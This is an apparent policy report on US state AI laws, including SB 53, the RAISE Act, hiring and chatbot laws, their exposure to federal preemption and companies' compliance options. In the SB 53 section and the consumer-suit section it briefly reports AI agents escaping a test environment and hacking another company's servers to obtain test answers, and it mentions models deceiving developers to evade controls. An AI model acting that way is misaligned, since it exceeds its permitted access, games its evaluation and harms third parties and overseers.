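No state is formally ineligible without a list, but states still cannot plan. A broadband office that wants to run digital literacy classes does not know whether NTIA will pay for them, and a legislator who supports an AI bill cannot tell colleagues whether it would cost the state any funding. The broadband office would face its problem even without the order, because NTIA has not decided which uses to permit for any state. The House Democrats argue that the delay is illegal because the statute requires NTIA to approve one final proposal covering both construction and other uses.

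The delay may also be weakening the threat. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the order. The money at stake is also likely to shrink. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that on 3 September NTIA announced another round of construction for places that earlier rounds had missed. The order's penalty covers only non-deployment funds, so money that NTIA moves into construction seems to fall outside it. NTIA did not say how much of the $21 billion the new round would use.

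Some Republicans want NTIA to go further. *GOP Sen. Ernst Takes a Final Shot at Wasteful BEAD Spending* (Hearn, 2026) reports that on 13 November Senator Joni Ernst of Iowa urged the agency to spend the savings on connecting places without service instead of on non-deployment activities. If NTIA spent all of the money that way, none would be left to withhold under section 5(a).

However, construction money can also carry conditions. In November, California accepted $1.4 billion to build networks, although consumer advocates feared that the terms would effectively nullify its net neutrality law. The state said it still wanted to enforce that law, Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. The dispute is not about AI, but it shows that even California, which can better afford to refuse federal money than most states, may accept it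 on terms it considers unlawful and contest them later.

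## Which state AI laws are most exposed?

Laws that hold companies responsible for biased outcomes are the most exposed to a federal challenge, and Illinois's HB 3773 is now the clearest target. A court is more likely to strike down limits on what chatbots may say to children than these bias laws, but the administration has more reason not to challenge those limits.

States have had to judge their exposure without the Commerce list. On 19 February 2026, Representatives Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York asked the Commerce Department to include Colorado's original AI law and New York's RAISE Act on the list, according to Office of Congressman Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026). The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) reported that California has enacted more AI regulations than any other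 state since 2016, so it has the most laws at stake.

| Law | Start date | Main duty | Likeliest ground of attack | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 942 | 2 August 2026 | Mark AI-generated images, video and audio | Free speech | The marker states a fact about a file's origin |
| Illinois HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Avoid AI with discriminatory effects at work, and tell workers about its use | Equal protection | Federal employment law has a similar rule |
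| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Audit hiring tools for bias and publish the results | Equal protection | The city sets no target for the results |
| California's employment rules | In stages from October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory tools, give notice, keep a human involved | Equal protection | They mostly apply older law to software |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Free speech | Developers describe their own procedures |
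| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | Free speech, interstate commerce | It closely matches California's law |
| California SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Identify companion chatbots as AI and protect users, especially minors | Free speech | The state has a strong interest in protecting children |
| Texas AI law | 1 January 2026 | Avoid building AI that is intended to discriminate or encourage self-harm | Vagueness | Liability depends on intent |

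As of early December 2026, no known lawsuit challenges any of these eight. xAI has sued over Colorado's law, Minnesota's nudification ban and California's training data law, AB 2013.

### Labels on AI-generated content

California's SB 942 helps people find out whether an AI system made a picture, video or recording. A company that provides such a system must put a hidden marker in each file, offer users an optional visible label, and give the public a free detection tool, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains. Each violation costs $5,000, and TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that each further day counts as another violation. A fault lasting 30 days could therefore cost $150,000. Only public officials can enforce the law.

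The original law covered systems with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which removed that threshold with immediate effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). This made the law easier to attack, because the first objection in the December order is that state rules burden start-ups, and a challenger can now point to small companies that have to build the markers and the tool.

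California can answer a free speech challenge by comparing the marker to country-of-origin labels on meat, which a federal appeals court upheld in 2014 as factual and uncontroversial. The comparison is imperfect because an AI image may be the user's own expression. In 2024 a federal judge blocked a California law on election deepfakes, partly because it made parodists attach a disclaimer so large that it could fill the screen. SB 942 largely avoids that problem because the user decides whether to add the visible label, and the hidden one does not interrupt anything.

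A commerce clause challenge would have to show a substantial extra cost. Companies that also operate in Europe have to mark their files there anyway. The chairs of the European working group on marking called the California and European rules "aligned" in a statement on the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

Further duties for large online platforms begin on 1 January 2027 and may be easier to challenge. Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from liability for their users' posts, expressly displaces inconsistent state laws. A platform could argue that California is penalising it for how it displays other people's files. This is one of the few cases in which an existing act of Congress might preempt part of a state AI law.

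### Laws on hiring and firing

HB 3773 amended the Illinois Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal. Employers also may not use ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, and they must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions.

Now that Colorado has repealed its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, Illinois's HB 3773 is the state law closest to the one the Justice Department attacked. The department could reuse its argument against disparate-impact liability. Federal law lets an employer defend a practice that affects groups unequally if it is job-related and necessary for the business. The department could also point out that HB 3773 contains no express defence of that kind, although a court could read one into the word "discrimination".

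Illinois has a good defense in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act's savings clause leaves state employment discrimination laws in force unless they require or permit something the Act forbids. The government would have to show that HB 3773 falls under that exception because it makes employers discriminate. But an employer can comply by removing a factor that does not predict performance, or by not using the tool. The ban on ZIP codes also helps the state, because ZIP codes can serve as a substitute for race.

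New York City's law is narrower. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion must have had an independent auditor test it within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 20 divided by 30, or 0.67. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of a possible problem.

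The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 has complied. The government could still argue that publishing the ratio pressures the employer to raise it. That claim is weaker than the one against Colorado, where a company faced liability for the disparity itself. A company would also have trouble with a free speech claim, because it must publish measurements, not an opinion about whether its tool is fair. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation, so employers have little reason to pay for a constitutional case.

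California has several sets of employment rules, which differ in exposure. MultiState's *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others* describes two that the state finalised in 2025:

- The Civil Rights Council's regulations apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems. They have been in force since October 2025.
- The state privacy agency's rules cover automated decisions about jobs, lending, housing, education and health care. People can often opt out of such decisions, according to MultiState's *California Writes the Playbook for AI Regulation*. Businesses that already use these systems have until January 2027 to comply with the main duties.

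Governor Gavin Newsom added a third set on 30 September 2026, when he signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". It forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. No other state has such a ban, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person has to corroborate the result, and the worker can ask what data the employer used. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that the state's chamber of commerce complained of "overly broad definitions".

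Only the Civil Rights Council's regulations depend on disparate impact. If a court struck them down, California's older discrimination statute would still apply to employers that use software. The administration's theory about truthful outputs applies poorly to SB 947, because the system's recommendation stays the same and a person decides whether to follow it.

### Safety laws for the largest developers

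California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights and controls internal use of its models, according to National Law Review. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments.

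The statute applies that term only to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists the ways a model might contribute: giving expert-level help with a biological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold.

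All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow and, according to O'Melveny's summary, covers theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if it leads to death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

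An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how narrow SB 53's reporting requirement is. OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, Mission Local reported, and a state emergency official told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law.

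A challenger could ask what SB 53 achieves if it missed the year's best-known AI safety incident. But the narrow definition also keeps the burden on developers small, and the attack makes it much harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November California's attorney general sued the company over the hacks, accusing it of poor safeguards and of obstructing state investigations. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions no claim under SB 53, so the case may not test the law.

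New York's RAISE Act was initially tougher than California's SB 53, but amendments brought it closer to that law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's $500 million threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been much harder to defend than a duty to publish.

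The remaining differences from SB 53 are easy for a company to manage. New York generally requires incident reports within 72 hours instead of 15 days, so a developer that meets New York's deadline will usually meet California's too. This undercuts the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. However, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Act as applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so developers could still raise the objection about published models that somebody else brings into the state. New York's financial regulator can also write further rules, which might add duties that are easier to challenge.

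The published risk assessment is the part of both laws most at risk. A court could block that requirement, as the Ninth Circuit blocked climate-risk reports in November, and leave the framework and the incident reports in place. An appeal over New York's law would go to the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow the climate ruling. In 2009 that court applied a lenient free speech test when it let New York City require calorie counts on chain restaurants' menus.

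R Street Institute's *Blue State AI Regulations Could Threaten U.S. Competitiveness* objects that the two states want to regulate frontier models beyond their borders because of "amorphous safety concerns". The states now have better evidence on safety than they did when the order appeared. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) points out that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators write stricter rules, and the states could sensibly present that to a judge as a local benefit.

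### Chatbots, children and Texas

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations and imitate a relationship. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users they know to be minors, they must also give regular break reminders and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed can sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Terms.Law (2026). On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, which adds independent child-safety audits and lets children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, sue.

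ABC News reported in June that the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. Two months later the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, so the promise is not reliable. Still, a suit against a chatbot law would be a strange choice for the administration, since such laws are popular in both parties. An injunction against California's attorney general also would not necessarily stop families from suing under SB 243.

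Chatbot companies have better arguments than the government's reluctance suggests. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, because the First Amendment protects the games and minors have speech rights. If courts treat a chatbot's answers as speech, a state that limits what chatbots may discuss with teenagers would face a similar problem. Limits on sexual material are safer from challenge, especially since the Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites in 2025, and a duty to tell users they are talking to a machine is safer than either kind of limit.

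SB 1119's audits could also conflict with the Ninth Circuit's ruling against mandatory reports on online risks to children. That reporting requirement was part of California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which the state has repealed and replaced with a law that WilmerHale calls similar but stricter.

Texas is the administration's natural ally, and its AI law fits the administration's views on bias. The law forbids companies to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, encourage self-harm or crime, or produce child sexual abuse material. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent to discriminate. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has 60 days to correct a violation before the state can sue. A company might argue that some of the bans are vague, but the intent requirement protects anyone who causes these harms by accident. The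 Justice Department has no evident reason to support such a challenge.

### Which laws are likeliest to be attacked, and which to fall?

The table ranks the laws by their risk of federal attack. The other column estimates the risk that a court would strike down one of a law's main duties, regardless of who sued.

| Law | Risk of federal attack | Risk in court |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | High | Low under current precedent |
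| California's employment discrimination rules | Fairly high | Low under current precedent |
| New York RAISE Act | Moderate | Moderate for published risk assessments, low for the rest |
| California SB 53 | Moderate | Moderate for published risk assessments, low for the rest |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Fairly low | Low |
| California SB 942 | Fairly low | Low, except perhaps for the platform duties |
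| Companion-chatbot laws | Low | Fairly high for limits on content, low for notices |
| Texas AI law | Very low | Low |

Bias laws drew the first federal challenge partly because the executive order emphasized them. Colorado's statute was the only one it named, and Baker Botts noted its particular focus on laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs". The administration was already campaigning against disparate impact in other areas. The Justice Department could also get into court easily by joining xAI's equal protection case.

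That route depends on a private company suing first, and none is known to have challenged HB 3773. Colorado's law covered lenders, landlords, insurers and AI developers as well as employers, and xAI was willing to sue over it. An Illinois employer may be less willing to sue for the right to use a hiring tool that disadvantages a protected group. A trade association or a software company seems a more likely plaintiff.

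The government would also need a new constitutional rule to win. If the Supreme Court adopted one, the risk to HB 3773 and California's regulations would immediately rise from low to very high. Until then, the threat of a suit helps the administration more than its chance of winning one. Colorado, for example, changed its law before any judge had considered the argument.

Safety-disclosure laws are easier to defend against the federal government because it has no obvious claim of its own. They do not classify people by race or sex, so the Justice Department could not challenge them on equal protection grounds. A free speech claim would belong to the developers, and a Commerce Clause claim is weak against laws that treat in-state and out-of-state companies alike and cost large developers little. A developer that sued would have a better case, but probably only against the risk-assessment requirements.

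Few developers seem eager to do that. Only a handful of companies meet the $500 million threshold, and OpenAI now wants a stronger law. The policy also has support on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point". The administration has itself restricted frontier models on national security grounds, which would make it harder to argue in court that the risks are imaginary.

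New York's RAISE Act ranks slightly above SB 53 because it does not take effect until 1 January 2027, which leaves time for a prompt challenge. A challenger seeking an injunction has to show urgent harm, and that is harder with SB 53, which has applied to developers for eleven months. A judge in Minnesota held a delay of less than three months against xAI.

### What legislatures did in 2026

The order did not stop states from passing AI laws. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025. The number of states enacting them fell from 39 to 29.

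The drop in the number of states with new laws has explanations other than the order, though it looks like the best evidence that the order deterred anyone. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so up to four of the ten missing states could not easily have passed a law. Ten of the states without a new law were still in session on 1 July.

If the threat to broadband money had worked, states with more money at stake should have passed fewer AI laws. Brennen's figures seemed to fit that in July, when states that had enacted AI laws averaged $742 million in BEAD funding and the others averaged $921 million. But he calculated that a law in California alone would reverse the pattern, raising the first average to $874 million and lowering the second to $780 million. California has since passed several. The averages also cover each state's whole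 share, most of which the order does not threaten. Party made little difference either, with about 61% of states under full Republican control having enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

The content of the laws changed more than their number:

| Subject | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 14 laws from more than 100 bills, 8 of them in Republican-controlled states and 6 in Democratic ones |
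| Data centres | 28 laws by 1 July, many of them giving states more control |
| Health insurers' use of AI | At least 6 laws, in states of both parties |
| Frontier safety | Illinois joined California and New York |
| Broad bans on algorithmic discrimination | Colorado repealed its duty, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" |

The order exempts child safety and data centres, among other subjects, from its proposal to Congress. Brennen suggests that these exemptions may have reassured legislators, but adds that both subjects would probably have attracted attention anyway. California and New York had passed their first chatbot laws before Trump signed the order.

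States were also narrowing their bills before the order. Two months earlier, Newsom vetoed the 2025 version of the No Robo Bosses Act because it placed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses (quoted in HR Dive). That version also covered hiring and promotion, while the one he signed in 2026 concentrates on discipline and dismissal. Colorado's leaders had wanted to revise their law since 2024. In New York, Hochul said she objected to how the RAISE Act was drafted.

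The order mattered little to some Illinois legislators. Asked about Trump's threat, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the state's new safety law, SB 315, told the Associated Press that "we're pretty independent". The law goes further than California's and New York's by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It passed almost unanimously, with Republican votes.

The more direct evidence of federal influence comes from Republican states. Axios reported in April that the White House was intervening there to change AI bills it disliked. White House officials were calling state legislators, which they could have done without an executive order. A Republican legislator who needs the president's goodwill may take such a call more seriously than a list Commerce has not yet published.

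## What should a company covered by a state AI law do while the dispute lasts?

A covered company should keep complying with the law, and sue if it has a good claim and a lot to lose. Most law firms that wrote about the order told clients to keep complying, and events in 2026 have supported that advice. The firms gave less attention to the states' general consumer-protection laws, which eight attorneys general used against OpenAI in October 2026.

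### What law firms told their clients

Gibson Dunn advised companies to "Stay the Course" four days after Trump signed the order. In a 9 February alert from the firm Wilson Elser, *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, Farmer (2026) wrote that states could enforce their AI laws until a court blocked a particular law or provision. Businesses should therefore build their compliance programmes around the state statutes. On 13 February, Jimerson Birr's *Trump Executive Order on AI* (2026) gave the same advice and called it the "unanimous" answer of every major law firm that had analysed the order.

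That was a slight exaggeration, because Ropes & Gray told clients to follow developments and be ready to adapt, without expressly telling them to keep complying. But none of these firms suggested that a company could stop complying. Weintraub's *Trump’s AI Executive Order*, written for California employers, explained that state laws would stay in effect unless a court blocked them or Congress displaced them. This advice was correct, although law firms also had a financial interest in giving it because they earn fees from compliance work.

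The firms differed more over the administration's chances in court. Gibson Dunn expected a commerce clause challenge to the main state laws to fail. Paul Hastings' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* called the strength of that argument "difficult to predict", because judges have wide discretion when they weigh a law's local benefits against its burden on interstate commerce. A client could treat the state rules as permanent if it believed Gibson Dunn, but would want a compliance system with parts it could switch off if it believed Paul Hastings.

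In March, Baker Botts suggested that companies prepare for either outcome by continuing to comply, listing the duties that a federal challenge might affect, and being ready to change their practices in any state where a court grants relief. Bloomberg Law's *How to Navigate President Trump’s Curbs on State AI Regulations* also recommended asking state attorneys general to clarify unclear duties. Informal contact may help, but in many states only public officials can request a formal opinion from the attorney general.

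### Why the order is no defence

If a state sues a company under its AI law, the company cannot use the order as a defence, because the order doesn't change state law or give companies any rights. The company can still argue that the Constitution or a federal statute overrides the state law. Ropes & Gray pointed out that companies often raise preemption as a defence, and that the administration might join such a case to support them.

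If a company stops complying and a judge later upholds the law, the company will have been breaking a valid law the whole time. The judge might reduce the penalty for an honest mistake about the Constitution, but such a mistake usually does not excuse the violation.

California's SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws. To rely on this clause, a developer would have to identify a federal law that preempts the act. SB 53 also excuses some misleading statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to publish a required document.

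### A developer that stops publishing

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue takes its SB 53 safety framework off its website in February 2027, citing the order. In March it releases a new model without the summary of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 also requires.

The developer could be fined up to $1 million per violation, or $2 million for the two missing documents. SB 53 does not make each additional day a separate violation, although the state might argue that a document missing for a long time should count as more than one.

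In April the attorney general sues the developer in a California court. The developer's argument about the order fails, so the developer turns to the First Amendment. If that fails too, the developer owes up to $2 million and still has to publish both documents. It probably could not get a federal court to step in, because under *Younger v. Harris* (1971) and later cases, federal judges usually refuse to interfere once a state's enforcement case is under way.

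This developer's managers might be tempted to pay a $2 million penalty rather than comply, since it is only 0.1% of the company's revenue, but each new model released without a report would be another violation. SB 53 also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general, so the company could not count on keeping its violations secret.

**A federal court blocks the law.** Suppose instead that California has not sued, and a rival developer persuades a federal judge to issue a preliminary injunction in May. The first developer may gain nothing, because *Trump v. CASA* generally limits an injunction to the parties who sued. Weil's *Supreme Court Ends Universal Injunctions* (2025) describes two ways for plaintiffs to get broader relief: bring a class action, or show that they need a wider order to get complete relief. The rival would get complete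 relief if California simply didn't enforce the law against it, so the state could still sue the first developer. For protection, the first developer would need its own injunction, a place in a class action, or perhaps membership in a trade association that had won an injunction.

**An appeals court overturns the injunction.** Suppose the developer wins its own injunction in June 2027, releases two more models without reports, and loses on appeal a year later. It still faces up to $2 million for what it did before the injunction. It is uncertain whether California can also penalise it for the two later models.

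In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.*, the Supreme Court left open whether a state can punish a company for what it did while an injunction blocked enforcement of the state's law. A federal judge had temporarily barred Illinois from enforcing its takeover law against MITE, and the company went ahead with its takeover bid. According to FindLaw, Justice John Paul Stevens thought Illinois might still prosecute MITE for what it did under the injunction. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought such an injunction should normally give permanent protection.

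An older case, *Oklahoma Operating Co. v. Love* (1920), favours companies. The Court wrote that a laundry with reasonable grounds for challenging the state's price limits should not have to pay penalties that built up during the case, even if it lost. Some legislators have tried to remove that protection. Texas wrote its 2021 abortion law to allow liability for conduct under an injunction that a court later lifted (Yeomans 2023, *The Enduring Protection of Prospective Relief*), but SB 53 has no such provision.

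| What happens | Most the developer could owe |
|---|---|
| California sues in April 2027 and wins | $2 million |
| A rival wins an injunction that covers only itself | $2 million, plus $1 million for each later model without a report |
| The developer wins its own injunction, then loses on appeal | $2 million, or $4 million if the state can penalise conduct during the injunction |

A company can reduce this uncertainty by asking for a clearly worded order. The agreed pause in xAI's Colorado case is a good model because it stops the attorney general from ever bringing a case over violations during the pause. Clear wording matters even more where penalties are high. If an appeals court lifted xAI's injunction in Minnesota and each image counted as a $500,000 violation, 100 images could cost the company $50 million.

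### When suing first makes sense

A company has the best reason to sue first when a law bans a valuable product or carries ruinous penalties, and much less reason when the law requires a document that would cost less to prepare than the lawsuit.

The company should also sue early. xAI's delay counted against it in Minnesota, where the law had been in force for two months before xAI won an injunction on appeal. But a company that sues very early must show, as xAI did in California, that the state is likely to enforce the law against it.

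Complying while suing is usually the safest course, because the company then risks no penalty if it loses. But the state's supporters can cite the company's compliance as evidence that the law does no harm, as xAI found in California. A company also cannot take back a published trade secret, so one with a real secret should seek an injunction before the deadline. It may not need one under SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the published documents if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

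### One policy for every state, or several?

A company should generally follow the strictest state's rules for documents and internal procedures. A developer that meets New York's deadline for incident reports has little reason to run a second, slower procedure for California, which would create more chances for error. The same is true of the annual audit that Illinois requires of large developers, because the auditor examines the company's practices as a whole.

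Duties owed to particular people are easier to vary by place. An employer can send the notice New York City requires about hiring tools only to candidates who live there, and stop sending it if a court blocks the law. Redesigning its whole hiring process around the notice would gain the employer little and be harder to reverse.

Jimerson Birr also advised companies to keep detailed records of tests and assessments, and to make their suppliers update AI systems when the rules change. Both are sensible, although the record of a test that found serious bias is damaging evidence if nobody acted on it.

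### How the advice held up

No court appears to have ruled that the order, or anything an agency did under it, displaced a state AI law. A company that stopped complying in February 2026 because of the order would still have no legal basis for doing so. Farmer correctly predicted that Colorado would be the Justice Department's first target and that the administration would not win quick, sweeping victories. Proskauer's *What President Trump’s AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* noted that many agencies seemed to have missed their March deadlines, but it still told employers to comply.

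The forecasts about federal agencies were less useful. Jimerson Birr told businesses that the Commerce evaluation would give them a clearer picture within 90 days, but Commerce still does not appear to have published it. The firm also thought spending on child-safety compliance was "more secure" because of the order's exceptions. The Justice Department's filing in the Minnesota case has since cast doubt on that.

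In Colorado, some companies that followed the advice spent money preparing for the original law, which was due to start on 30 June 2026, only for the legislature to replace its duties in May. They could reuse some of the work, such as their lists of AI systems and the documentation for those systems, for the new law that starts in January. Preparing was still reasonable, because in February nobody could know that legislators would agree on a replacement. But companies need to check the dates they are given. Farmer's alert still listed 1 February 2026 as the start date months after Colorado had postponed it.

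### Suits under general consumer law

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. The suits relied mainly on laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, which apply to companies in almost every industry. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans and Arizona's is a Democrat, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association.

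The states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and exposing children to harm. Arizona also alleges that the company designed the chatbot to make users dependent on it, offered unlicensed medical and legal advice, and hid incidents in which its AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other companies. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may predate the version for teenagers OpenAI introduced in August.

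Before these suits, Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* had described an earlier complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the state asked a court in September to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails.

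The December order would do little to stop such cases. Gibson Dunn read it as aimed at "AI centric" laws, and Farmer thought it unclear whether it covered general ones. Even if it does, the Justice Department would struggle to argue that a state ban on deception conflicts with federal policy, because the FTC enforces a very similar ban. On the day the states sued, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about security incidents and marketing.

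General consumer law may also be a greater legal risk to a developer than the AI statutes. SB 53 does not let California stop a company from developing a model, but the eight states are seeking injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts particular safeguards. The penalties can also be larger. California's false-advertising law allows up to $2,500 per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, and both the attorney general and local prosecutors can sue. If a court counted each of 10,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $25 million, or 25 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

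### How to word claims about accuracy and safety

Both the states and the FTC can take action against a company over its advertising. The FTC's proposed policy statement treats secret changes to a model's answers as deceptive. The best protection against both is to make specific claims and keep the evidence for them.

A company that sells a hiring tool should not call it "unbiased" or "the most accurate available" unless it can prove that. It could instead write, "In our March 2026 test on 5,000 past applications, the tool's predictions were correct 78% of the time." If the company has adjusted the tool to reduce differences between groups, and the adjustment affects accuracy, it should disclose that to the employer in the same place. It does not have to describe the adjustment as ideological. It also need not wait for the FTC to adopt the policy statement, because hiding something that matters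 to customers can already be deceptive.

Safety claims need the same care. "Safe for teenagers" is a promise about every conversation, and a single bad transcript can make it look false. The company can more easily defend a description of what its filters block, how often they failed in testing, and which version it tested. It should check these statements whenever it updates the model, because the update may make old figures wrong. It should also check its published safety framework, because a developer that posts one to satisfy California and then ignores it may have deceived customers in other states as well.

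## What could Congress do that the president cannot?

Congress could use its power over interstate commerce to displace most state AI laws with a single statute. It could also fix the legal weaknesses in the December order, for example by writing an AI condition into the broadband programme or by giving the FTC clear power to preempt state laws. By early December 2026 it had done none of this. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, had not left committee, and one of its two main sponsors was rewriting it to protect stricter state laws.

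### How a preemption clause works

Small differences in the wording of an express preemption clause greatly affect which state laws it displaces. The broad phrase "relating to" in the 1978 airline law reaches even general state rules on deceptive advertising. The federal spam law displaces only a state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email.

Two cases about California pork show that a clause in a federal statute can block a state law that would otherwise stand. In the 2023 case, California could ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs because no federal statute preempted the ban. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Congress had included a clause barring states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate, and the Court held that a state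 could not avoid that clause by regulating the sale instead.

Most preemption clauses come with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that stay in force but does not always protect them completely. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a federal safety statute preserved people's right to sue carmakers, but the Supreme Court blocked a suit over a missing airbag because it conflicted with a federal rule that let carmakers choose among safety devices.

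### Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate

The Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not order state legislatures to pass laws or refrain from passing them. The case concerned a 1992 federal statute that barred states from authorising sports betting. New Jersey repealed parts of its own ban anyway, sports leagues sued, and the Court struck down the federal provision.

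Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion set two conditions for valid preemption. Congress must be using a power the Constitution gives it, and the provision must be best read as regulating private parties. The betting provision failed because it gave private parties no rights and placed no duties on them.

The airline statute passes this test even though it says that states "may not enact or enforce" certain laws. Alito explained that it actually gives airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal limits. A clause's wording therefore matters less than whether it gives private parties a right or a duty.

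If Congress wrote only "No state may pass a law on artificial intelligence for ten years," the moratorium would invite a challenge under *Murphy*. Congress could reduce the risk by writing, "For ten years, a company may develop an AI model and offer it in interstate commerce without complying with state requirements specific to AI." A court would probably uphold this version, though opponents might object that it replaces state rules with no federal ones. Congress can choose deregulation as long as it enacts that choice, and AI companies would remain subject to federal laws such as the ban on deception.

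### Two failures in 2025

The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate was using a procedure that avoids the filibuster but generally limits a bill to spending and revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money. That version also avoided a conflict with *Murphy*, because a state could refuse the money.

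State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the plan, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than voted to remove it, because Cruz voted for removal once he had clearly lost.

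Supporters then tried the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year, but that failed too.

### The White House framework and the June draft

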